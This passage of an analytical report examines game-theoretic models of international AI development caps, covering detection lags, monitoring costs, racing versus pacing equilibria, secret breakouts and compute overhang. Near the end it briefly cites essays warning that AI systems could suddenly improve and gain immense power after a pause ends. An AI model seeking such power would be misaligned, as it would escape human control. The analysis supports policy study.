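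If interim returns are equal in every case, the condition reduces to h < c / G. In the example with c = 1, the cap holds if the chance of AGI arriving in the next round is below 62.5 percent. The same reasoning extends to slow detection, which Abraham and colleagues do not model. In that case, the chance that AGI arrives before the rival notices the breach must be below 62.5 percent. A two-year detection lag may leave the cap intact if AGI is decades away but break it if AGI is expected within a year.

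When AGI is far off, the countries' choices depend mostly on what they earn before it arrives. Abraham and colleagues conclude that stable cooperation is then possible as long as R′ exceeds P′, meaning that the countries earn more from existing AI when both hold back than when both race. They do not argue that R′ does exceed P′. Faster development may well produce better products in the meantime, and if P′ is higher than R′ and AGI is distant enough, both countries prefer a race to joint restraint, so the threat of a race deters neither.

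Three assumptions limit what we can learn about caps from the model. A country that accelerates improves its odds of being first but doesn't bring AGI any closer, because h is fixed. Both countries also assess the risks and benefits identically. These two assumptions may make restraint look easier than it is. The third is that the baseline pace is a more careful way of building AGI, which eventually arrives whatever the countries do. Abraham and colleagues list the first two as limitations, and stress that punishment can work only if countries can detect acceleration.

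### A breach that ends the game

Grim trigger works only if the rival can still respond when it discovers the breach. A breakout that wins a decisive advantage removes that ability, as happens in Gan's game when detection comes too late.

To see what this does to the repeated game, suppose the rival notices a breach after k periods with probability q, and that otherwise the breaching party keeps getting T for ever. The condition for the cap to hold becomes

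q × δᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With Gan's payoffs, q must be at least 32 percent even when δ = 1, so no discount factor is high enough if q is 30 percent. Patience cannot replace detection here, because a patient party gives as much weight to a permanent victory as to a permanent race. Impatience raises the minimum q, which is 46 percent with monthly periods, a lag of twelve months and δ = 0.97. Gan likewise notes that discounting would increase the monitoring his countries need.

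Winning may also be worth more than T, the payoff while the contest is still open. If winning brought 4 per period instead of 3.2, even a perfectly patient party would break the cap unless its chance of getting caught in time was at least 50 percent.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyse a breach that leads to a race with one outright winner. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how their owners have used them, and ask whether an agreement based on such chips would be stable. They set the value of the agreement at 1, and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If a win is worth W, the race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the country that breaches first wins with probability w, the agreement is stable when

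W × (1 − d) × w < 1.

The discount factor has disappeared. Detection affects w, the breaching country's chance of winning, which stays near one half if the rival notices quickly but may be much higher if it notices late. Aarne and Petrie take W = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, which makes the agreement stable as long as w is below 74 percent. If W is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, just above even odds.

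Their value for W is a compromise. A state that mostly wants to keep what it has would put W near 1, while one that values territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it anywhere from 2 to 10. They also concede that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than their formula implies. By their inequality, a high enough risk makes the agreement stable whatever the value of w. That happens when d exceeds 1 − 1/W, or one third for W = 1.5. (The report gives this threshold as 1/W, which agrees with the inequality only when W = 2.)

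### False alarms

Inspectors may also report a breach that never happened. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members cannot observe one another's output. When the market price falls, a member may have secretly sold more than its share, or demand may have dropped. The firms in their model respond to a low price with a temporary price war, even though nobody cheats in equilibrium.

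Occasional price wars help keep the cartel together, even though they seem wasteful when each firm can work out that the others have kept to the agreement. If the firms excused low prices on those grounds, each could cheat and blame weak demand.

A cap with imperfect monitoring has the same difficulty. Suppose inspectors raise a false alarm in 5 percent of periods when both parties comply, and a correct alarm in 50 percent of periods when one party breaches. With Gan's payoffs and δ = 0.95, a cap without false alarms would be worth 30 more to each party than permanent racing. If the parties respond to any alarm by racing permanently, this gain falls to 15.4, and the cap lasts 20 periods on average.

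A shorter punishment preserves more of the gain from the cap. If the parties race for two periods after each alarm and then return to the cap, the cap is worth 27.5 more than permanent racing. A party that breaches the cap then gains 0.7 immediately but loses an expected 1.14 from the punishment, so it ends up worse off. Racing for only one period is too mild to deter a breach, because the expected loss is 0.61, less than the 0.7 gain.

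Short punishments work for a cartel because the cartel can restore the old price after a price war. AI developers cannot unlearn what they discover during two periods of racing, and one of them might win or cause a catastrophe in that time. A party that responds to alarms by racing may therefore end the cap permanently over a false alarm, while a party that ignores doubtful alarms encourages real breaches. More accurate monitoring reduces both risks.

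### Patience and the terms of the deal

Patience helps parties keep a cap once they have agreed on one, but Fearon argues that it can also delay agreement. States usually have several possible agreements and disagree about which is best. Negotiators of an AI cap might differ over how high to set it, how much inspection to allow, or whether the leading country may keep its lead.

Fearon models this stage as a war of attrition. Two states prefer different deals, and each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Until one does, both bear the cost of not cooperating. The better deal is worth g more per year than the worse one, and each state loses n per year without an agreement. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

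g / [r × (1 + 2n − g)].

With g = 1, n = 5 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the states wait one year on average. If the discount rate falls to 5 percent, the average wait rises to two years, because a more patient state puts more value on the future years of better terms and loses less by waiting. The same change doubles the longest detection lag at which the enforcement condition still holds.

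The result is less certain when states can offer compromises. If they know each other's costs and can divide the benefits however they like, the standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. If each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, long delays remain possible, because a state can hold out to show that it can bear the delay. Fearon notes that a focal point, an obvious solution that both sides recognize, might speed up agreement.

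States also settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a short time. States that believe decisive AI is near could therefore agree on a cap sooner but find it harder to enforce.

The leading country may need better terms to join an agreement. With W = 1.5 and d = 10 percent in Aarne and Petrie's formula, a country that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning the race gets 1.08 from racing and only 1 from an equal agreement. They suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to close the gap, which would give the two sides one more thing to bargain over.

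Past negotiations are a limited guide to whether cheating or bargaining is the greater obstacle. Fearon cites studies of arms control, trade and finance in which states argued mainly over terms and seemed to worry little about cheating. He warns that this record is biased, because states that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to negotiate seriously over it and are more likely to sign something vague, discuss how monitoring might work, or not negotiate at all.

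## Models of two racing firms that share the risk of disaster

The repeated games above treat the danger of a race as a fixed deduction from the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the danger builds up as the race goes on, and each firm can change its speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit will slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

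### Speeds, profits and hazard

A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and the more capable firm sets the frontier. The safety threshold rises at rate g, a fixed fraction of full speed. The firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, only while the frontier is above the threshold. The hazard either stays level or grows with how far above the threshold the frontier is. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up. A second firm close behind the leader adds no risk, because the hazard depends on the leader's capability alone and not on the follower's.

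A firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂), where α > β > 0. At full speed, a firm raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β, so if both race, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. In a disaster, the firms lose only their future profits. The discount rate r must exceed α − β, because otherwise an endless race without risk would have infinite value.

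Suppose the firms start level and exactly on the threshold. For each unit of present profit, the value of the future to each firm is

R = 1 / [r − g(α − β)] if both pace, and

P = 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ] if both race.

The actual hazard may rise as the race goes on. Here λ is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give the race the same value.

### Where racing and pacing are equilibria

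If both firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Mutual pacing is worth more than mutual racing if the hazard exceeds that gain. A firm deciding alone takes its rival's speed as given, so racing adds more to its profit growth, (1 − g)α. These two gains are the cutoffs in the main theorem.

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium has level firms pacing along the threshold for ever.
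- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions and is the firm's best choice from every position.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. They choose a hazard that rises with distance and has an effective value of 0.9. Mutual pacing is then worth 0.4 and mutual racing 0.3448. They don't specify the length of a period. If it is thirty years, the discount rate is 10 percent a year and the cutoffs are disaster risks of 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year. Full speed then raises a firm's profits by 6.7 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 3.3 percent.

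The next table expresses the example as the four payoffs used for caps. The calculations use the same hazard at every distance above the threshold to keep the arithmetic simple. T is the racing firm's payoff and S is the pacing firm's payoff when one firm races for ever and the other paces for ever without reacting.

| Hazard | T | R | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.29 | Racing only |
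| 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Pacing, not racing |

At 0.4, both firms prefer racing to a cap. At 0.9, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and a cap can last only because each firm would react if the other breached it. At 1.2, the payoffs form an assurance game, because running ahead alone is too dangerous to be worthwhile.

The game of Chicken never arises, for the same reason as in Abraham and colleagues' model. A second racing firm does not raise the risk of disaster, so a firm that holds back while its rival races earns less without making disaster less likely.

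Racing is not an equilibrium in the last row, even though P is still above S, because an equilibrium must hold when one firm is ahead as well as when the two are level. Level firms would keep racing, since neither can lower the frontier alone, but a leader at the threshold would do better to pace for a while and face no risk during that time.

### What a lone slowdown earns

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what the leader expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh start one firm on the threshold at 0.20 and the other behind it at 0.10. If the leader slows to the threshold's pace, the follower closes the gap in 0.2 periods (six years, if a period is thirty years). The leader runs no risk in that time and collects 0.150. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to race as well, and the rest of the game is worth 0.189 to it. The total is 0.3396, slightly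 less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so a leader that expects this doesn't slow down.

If the follower instead paced once it drew level, the rest would be worth 0.220 and the total would be 0.370, so the leader would slow down first. The two cases differ only in what the follower does later, so a credible promise about that would be enough to move the firms from one equilibrium to the other.

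Firms that start far above the threshold may not pace even when pacing is an equilibrium. They would have to pause until safety caught up, giving up growth while the danger continued. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and thirty-year periods, two evenly matched firms would accept a pause of up to about 3.7 years. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would race forever. A cap is therefore easier to adopt before the firms have gone far beyond what they can make safe.

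### Faster safety research and patience

Faster progress on safety favours racing because racing firms stay closer to the threshold, which makes the race less dangerous. It also favours pacing because pacing firms can move faster and so give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first, assuming that the hazard rises no faster at large distances from the threshold than at small ones. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium when g is 0.5. At g = 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and pacing becomes an equilibrium too. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2, and racing is no longer an equilibrium.

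Safety research that nearly keeps up with full speed doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium, though. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, racing firms stay close to the threshold and run little risk. In the example, as g approaches 1, racing remains an equilibrium as long as the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of distance.

Patience favours pacing when the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the discount rate drops out of both cutoffs, so patience makes no difference.

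### Racing as the threat behind pacing

The strategies so far do not depend on how the firms reached their positions. Fudenberg and Koh also allow strategies that react to past conduct, such as grim trigger. They show that permanent pacing is sustainable if and only if each firm's payoff from it is at least as high as from mutual racing, R ≥ P. The result holds for a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

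The condition is necessary because a firm can always secure at least P by racing, even if its rival races too, so no punishment is harsher than mutual racing. It is sufficient because, below that limit on the hazard, racing is the best reply to a racing rival from every position, which makes the threat to race credible. T plays no part because each firm sees a breach at once, and Fearon found that states would have no enforcement problem in that case.

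R must be at least P at every level of capability that the firms will reach. They can't sustain permanent pacing if they foresee a point at which racing will be better for either of them.

A self-enforcing agreement can still be unsafe. When r + λ is less than α, the same threat can support an arrangement in which the firms take turns racing, with one waiting while the other races. Both earn more than they would from pacing, but they run a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough, permanent racing is the only outcome, even when strategies can depend on the whole history.

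### Hidden internal models

AI companies usually have more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the model is invisible to the rival and brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that stops pacing therefore moves at speed 1 instead of g for a time L before its rival sees anything. By then it leads by L(1 − g), and the rival can't close the gap by racing because neither firm can exceed full speed. Until disaster strikes, the firm that stopped pacing earns e^(β(1−g)L) times what it would earn in a level race.

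If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, as before. If it is between the cutoffs at every distance above the threshold, pacing holds up to a cutoff lag L*, at which a breach pays exactly R. With a constant hazard and a finite T, this becomes

L* = T × ln [(T − P) / (T − R)].

That is Fearon's condition for the longest detection lag, with 1/T in place of the discount rate. In the example, L* is 0.61 periods, or about 18 years.

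If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing holds however long a firm takes to notice that its rival is racing. Even a firm that raced forever without its rival noticing would earn no more than R, so each firm paces without any threat.

The 18-year figure depends on the example's mild rivalry. The next table compares it with a fiercer rivalry, in which full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 45 percent. In both cases, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, the threshold moves at half of full speed, and the hazard is constant.

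| Disaster risk per year above the threshold | Longest lag, mild rivalry | Longest lag, fierce rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 years | pacing fails |
| 3% | 18 years | 3.5 months |
| 5% | no limit | 1.4 years |
| 10% | no limit | 3.8 years |

Nobody has measured α, β or λ for AI companies, but the table shows how a lag that hardly matters in a slow industry can break an agreement in one where a small lead brings most of the profit. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator, because this shortens L. Revealing progress wouldn't start the pacing by itself, since mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

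### Stopping for good beside a rival that may not

Two months earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, studied firms that develop at full speed until they stop, after which they can't restart. This model has no safety threshold. Disaster can strike only while the frontier is moving, so once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep the profits from what they have built.

If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the race ends no later than the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from advancing while the rival stands still. A firm racing alone would stop at that point, so either firm can make both stop there by stopping first.

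When news travels slowly, a firm that stops loses profit to its rival's progress and remains exposed to disaster until the rival notices. If news is slow enough, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, although there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. With a constant hazard λ above α, racing for ever is an equilibrium when the average delay is longer than (λ − α + β) / (rα). For r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the limit is 15 periods. If a period is a year, a race with these values leads to disaster after one year on average. Firms would accept such a long delay because each firm's future is worth ten years of current profit if both stop and 1.2 years if neither does.

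When news is faster than that, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each wants to stop second because a firm that keeps going until it learns that its rival has stopped gains a small lead. While each waits for the other, the frontier moves past the point where they would otherwise have stopped. Once monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the monitoring delay.

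Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. A company whose leaders dismissed the danger would behave the same way. The outcome depends on the probability each firm assigns to the other being rational. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if that probability is below 8.7 percent. Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, rational firms may stop together or race for ever. Above 17.4 percent, a rational firm gains by stopping first if its rival is likely enough to keep racing otherwise, so permanent racing becomes unlikely. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race for ever is at most 4.4 percent.

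A small improvement in monitoring between parties with very low trust could rule out an agreement that was possible before. If each firm puts the probability at 8.3 percent and the average delay is longer than about 28 months, both can stop on an agreed date, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would be worse. If the delay is between about seven and 28 months, waiting for proof is the better choice, so both firms wait and neither stops. Below about seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first and rely on a rational rival to follow. The low percentages reflect the extreme stakes in this example, and better monitoring doesn't rule out agreement when trust is high.

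*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that can give up safety for better performance in a race to use a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are far apart compete less. Disclosure can also raise the risk, presumably when states learn that they are close and that a little less caution could decide the race. Races in which a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning are usually more dangerous. Inspections to check that rivals are keeping a cap would probably also reveal their relative strength, so the cap may be harder to keep if they turn out to be close.

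### What the two-firm models leave out

The model assumes that the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Supporters of racing dispute this because they think safety researchers need the most capable models. If slowing down cut the threshold's pace from 0.5 to 0.1 in the first example, mutual pacing would be worth 0.345, the same as racing, so the firms would gain nothing from it. Firms in the model also can't put part of their budgets into safety, which could make pacing more rewarding.

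*Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping ends the danger, and a higher hazard then makes firms stop sooner. Fudenberg and Koh note that this reverses if systems already built carry a permanent risk that stopping doesn't remove, because a firm then weighs only the additional risk from going further. With a discount rate of 10 percent, adding one percentage point to the yearly risk of disaster reduces the firm's value by about 10 percent if there was no risk before, but by only about 5 percent if the risk was already 10 percent. Firms already facing a high risk therefore have less to lose and race for longer.

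Both models assume two identical firms that agree on the hazard and lose only their profits in a disaster. Firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier to sustain. For unequal rivals, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a country behind in a risky technology holds back from using it until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the country isn't very capable. The result can differ when the rivals are highly hostile.

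In both models, a rival can respond to a breach only by racing or keeping going, and it can always do so because no lead is large enough to end the contest. Each firm's top speed is also fixed, so a hidden AI model can't speed up the research that produces the next one. If it could, the lead after a lag of L would be larger than L(1 − g) and might keep growing after the rival noticed.

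## Secret breakouts and growing overhang: why a cap may hold only for a time

The models so far treat the time a party has to respond to a breach as fixed. Gan argues that this time shrinks while a cap is in force, even if nobody breaches it. His two countries stop improving their AI systems but keep building data centres, so a country that decides to cheat in the second year can advance faster than it could have in the first. A cap that enforces itself at the start may therefore stop doing so later.

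In his example, both countries have already reached the cap, so it acts as a pause. One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying published methods or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Learning from the leader closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows. If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up.

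Suppose the follower is six units behind and advances one unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from learning and 0.2 from its own research. Once the gap has halved, learning adds only 0.4 a month. Close to the leader's level, almost all progress comes from research, at 0.2 a month. If D is the gap, a is the monthly progress from research and f is the share of the gap that learning closes each month, then

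catch-up time = ln(1 + f × D / a) / f.

Here f is 0.8 / 6, and the catch-up time is 12 months.

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months and guesses that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. The share of progress that comes from learning is inferred from these judgments. With a 12-month catch-up time, that share is 94 percent for a four-month lead, 80 percent for six months and 58 percent for eight. In Gan's full model, where computing power also grows and better AI speeds up research, learning supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first.

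A leader that pauses alone therefore has at most a year before the follower overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent in a race, 27 percent with a 12-month joint pause, 7 percent with 24 months and 2.3 percent with 36 months. These figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches AI that surpasses top human scientists. If the second country's development remains dangerous until it gets there too, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79 percent.

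### What monitoring must deter and what it can cost

A joint pause lasts only if neither country gains from a secret breakout. In Gan's game, the two countries first agree on how intensely to monitor each other, and each then decides whether to comply. Let m be the average number of findings a month while a breach is under way, and w the response window in months. Findings are always true and arrive at random, so the chance that one arrives in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Both countries pay for monitoring whatever they do afterwards, so its cost doesn't affect the choice between complying and breaching. As in the simpler version of Gan's game, a country complies if the chance of timely detection is at least (T − R) / (T − P), which requires

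m ≥ ln[(T − P) / (R − P)] / w.

With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0), the logarithm is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, which means one finding every 31 months on average. Monitoring at that rate gives a 32 percent chance of timely detection, the minimum needed with these payoffs.

The second bound comes from cost. Gan assumes that each country pays 27m for monitoring. Since the cap is worth R − P = 1.5 more than a race, neither will pay more than 1.5, and m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. The two bounds are compatible only if

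w ≥ 0.383 / 0.056 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. With a shorter one, monitoring that could deter a breach would cost more than the cap is worth.

Deterrence of this kind gives little protection if a government tries to break out anyway. At the lowest intensity that deters, a breakout succeeds 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take an intensity of 0.19 and place a burden of 5.2 on each country, more than three times its gain from the cap. Even if both countries put their whole gain into monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would succeed about half the time. The cap depends on each government judging its chances correctly, and a leader who overrated the prize would probably get away with a breach.

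### How the window closes

If the follower cheats, the response window equals the time it needs to catch up, minus any delay before the leader can restart. If the leader cheats, Gan sets the window at 12 months. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. The speed of a secret programme therefore doubles with each year of the pause, while the visible gap between the two countries stays the same.

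| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the cap after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The cap's value drops below that of a race (1.0) at month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breach at month 24, but neither country would want to pay for it.

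Inspection rules that suit the start of a pause can become useless later. Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to find any breach within a year, and the follower starts a secret programme at month 12. Inspectors who discover it ten months later would meet the standard, but the follower would already have caught up after 8.61 months. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time or an earlier planned restart.

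The cap could fail before month 18.9, since Gan solves the game separately for each review date and does not model what the countries expect at later ones. If both countries foresee that the cap will collapse at month 19, keeping it at month 12 extends it by only seven months and is probably worth less than 2.5. Gan notes that repeated renewals could also help the cap last, because each country would then have more future cooperation to lose.

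### What moves the end date

The next table changes one part of Gan's example at a time.

| Change | Cap supportable until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
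| Leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Leader would get 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Leader's window also shrinks as computing power grows | 12.4 |

Halving the cost of monitoring halves the critical window to 3.45 months. The cap then holds until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the planned restart. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. Over a longer pause, monitoring would have to keep getting cheaper. By Gan's equations, its cost would have to halve by about month 37 for the cap to hold that long.

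The parties could write matched safety research into the agreement, committing the follower to do as much of it as the leader, with inspectors checking this along with the pause. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in his game, lowering it to 6.8 percent and raising R from 2.5 to 2.6. A higher R weakens the temptation to breach and makes both countries willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months. The commitment has to lapse if either side breaches, because safety research that made a breakout or a race safer would also raise T and P.

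As in the one-shot game, a follower with a smaller share of control is more tempted to break the cap. It also gains less from the cap and will pay less for monitoring, so both bounds tighten.

### When the rivals are nearly equal

The calibrated follower depends heavily on learning, so it needs twice its six-month lag to catch up. A follower that is also six months behind but has more computing power of its own catches up faster.

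| Follower's initial progress that comes from learning | Window at the start (months) | Cap supportable until month |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 | never |
| None, and computing power equals the leader's | 4.4 | never |

Deterring the last of these followers takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first. At half the monitoring cost, a cap between that follower and the leader could start, because 4.4 months exceeds the critical window of 3.45 months. The cap would then last about five months, by Gan's formula for a follower that doesn't learn from the leader.

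If the two countries are also equal in capability, the one that cheats is ahead at once, and how long a cap can hold depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a breakout wins once it has made as much progress as full-speed development makes in its first six months, a cap is never supportable at the baseline cost. If it needs nine months' worth of progress, the cap lasts until month 5.7, and if it needs twelve, until month 12.4.

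The assumption about what makes a lead decisive also matters when the countries are unequal. Gan assumes that the frozen leader loses the contest once the follower overtakes it. But in his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day while the leader waits out the full 36 months still doesn't reach the most advanced level first, because once ahead it has nobody to learn from and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and reaches that level first, at month 39.6. A secret advance by this follower is therefore worth deterring only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it could be used for an attack.

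### Which results depend on the numbers

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, but he proves that the follower's catch-up time falls towards zero during a pause whenever its computing power grows and it can do some research of its own. If the payoffs and the monitoring cost stay fixed, the cap must eventually become unsupportable. When Gan doubles the time that full-speed development takes from 18 to 36 months, the cap's end date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

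The date is much less reliable. The game assumes a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, while the simulation that supplies the catch-up times gives 80 percent. With the simulation's own risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than answer a breach during the first 6.1 months, before safety research has made a race less dangerous. The cap can therefore hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan also tries a version in which full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent. That makes a race less frightening and the cap less valuable, so the cap lasts only until month 0.1 at the original monitoring cost and until month 5.3 at half that cost.

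### Does unused computing power really pile up?

A cap may hold only for a time because of overhang, the chips and other inputs that accumulate under the cap and could be put to use quickly if it broke. Gan assumes that computing power grows as fast under a pause as without one, and lists this among his model's limitations. A cap may reduce the reward for building chips, which would slow that growth.

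*Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay drafted in 2023, argues that if developers cannot train larger models, they will buy fewer chips, chipmakers will invest less in research and factories, and fewer people will enter the field. Some of these steps have to happen in sequence, so developers could not make up for all the lost time as soon as a pause ended. The essay treats the chip shortage of that period as evidence that manufacturers were cautious even during a boom and would be more cautious if their largest customers stopped growing.

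Readers of the essay made two main objections. The first was that companies would still need chips to run existing models, and that makers of graphics chips also have other customers. The second was that investment responds slowly. One reader thought that projects already under way would keep hardware research going for several years, and that people would avoid the field only if they expected a long pause.

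Another reader estimated how large the overhang might be after three years. Three new generations of chips, each four times better than the last, would provide 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Better algorithms would add another factor of 64, and spending that doubled every year would add a factor of 8. A developer could then start a training run about 32,000 times as large as before. The estimate assumes that chipmakers would keep up their pace without new demand from training and that willingness to spend would keep growing during the pause, which is much of what the essay disputes.

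The strength of these arguments depends on what the cap allows. A ban on all AI work would remove most of the demand for advanced chips, while a ban on only the largest training runs would leave demand for running models largely intact. The think tank IFP proposes giving companies incentives, once automated AI research passes a risk threshold, to move computing power to running models and building new applications. This would make a slowdown cheaper for companies, but it would also pay for more chips. A cap set well above present capability would encourage companies to keep buying chips until they reached it.

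The overhang probably also depends on whether people expect the cap to last. A company or government that expects a cap to collapse has reason to keep building data centres to be ready for the race that would follow. Building data centres does not breach the cap, and each side can defend it as insurance. An overhang may therefore grow fastest under a cap that nobody trusts, which is also the cap that most needs a long response window.

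In Gan's equations, the window shrinks more slowly when computing power grows more slowly. If the cap halved the growth rate, so that computing power doubled once a year, the window would start at 13.3 months and would not shrink to 6.89 months until about month 42, after the planned pause had ended. If neither country added chips, the window would stay at about 15 months.

### Unused algorithms

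The countries in Gan's model also stop all research that would make their AI more capable. In practice, better methods may accumulate along with chips. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause companies could stockpile training data, and that their staff would still find ways to run models more efficiently. One reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* thought that pausing only the largest training runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem in place, because nearly all other research would continue.

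Better algorithms let a secret programme do more with the same chips, so they should affect the window much as faster growth in computing power does. When Gan assumes that computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the cap fails at month 10.9. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity that data centres use, but neither check would reveal an algorithm that exists only in a few researchers' notes.

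How much algorithms would improve under a cap depends on what limits their progress now. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the main limit is computing power for experiments. If so, limiting experiments would also slow algorithmic progress, and a cap that covers small runs would leave a modest overhang. The paper's model also assumes there will be no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software without needing more chips. If one began, the forecasts would no longer be accurate, and the overhang could be larger.

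Stopping research can make later AI progress faster if chips keep accumulating. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* tracks three kinds of overhang: uninvested money, future hardware improvements and future software improvements. It finds that if powerful AI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff (a period of very rapid progress). Developers could then run many AI researchers at once, and those researchers would find easy improvements that humans had not yet discovered. More investment in chips also raises the maximum speed.

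### What happens when a cap ends

An overhang may also make the period after a cap more dangerous. An early essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would make it more likely that one or a few AI systems suddenly improve and gain immense power. The AI Futures Project, which supports an international agreement, shares part of this concern and warns of a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

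AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for past technologies in which progress jumped after a restriction ended and concluded that there were none. A reader commenting on a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong suggested the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships after the First World War, as an example. According to the reader, the United States built better ships within the weight limits, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty when it reached its limits. In this example, parties gained strength within a cap until one of them preferred to leave, which is closer to Gan's clock than to a sudden jump in technology.

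*Against argument from overhang risk* questions whether the jump would greatly shorten the time developers have to work with increasingly powerful models before superintelligence arrives. Suppose they would have about two years without a pause. An overhang shortens that period only if developers can use up the overhang in less than two years. The essay argues that this is unlikely, because several inputs would have fallen behind at the same time and would take time to recover.

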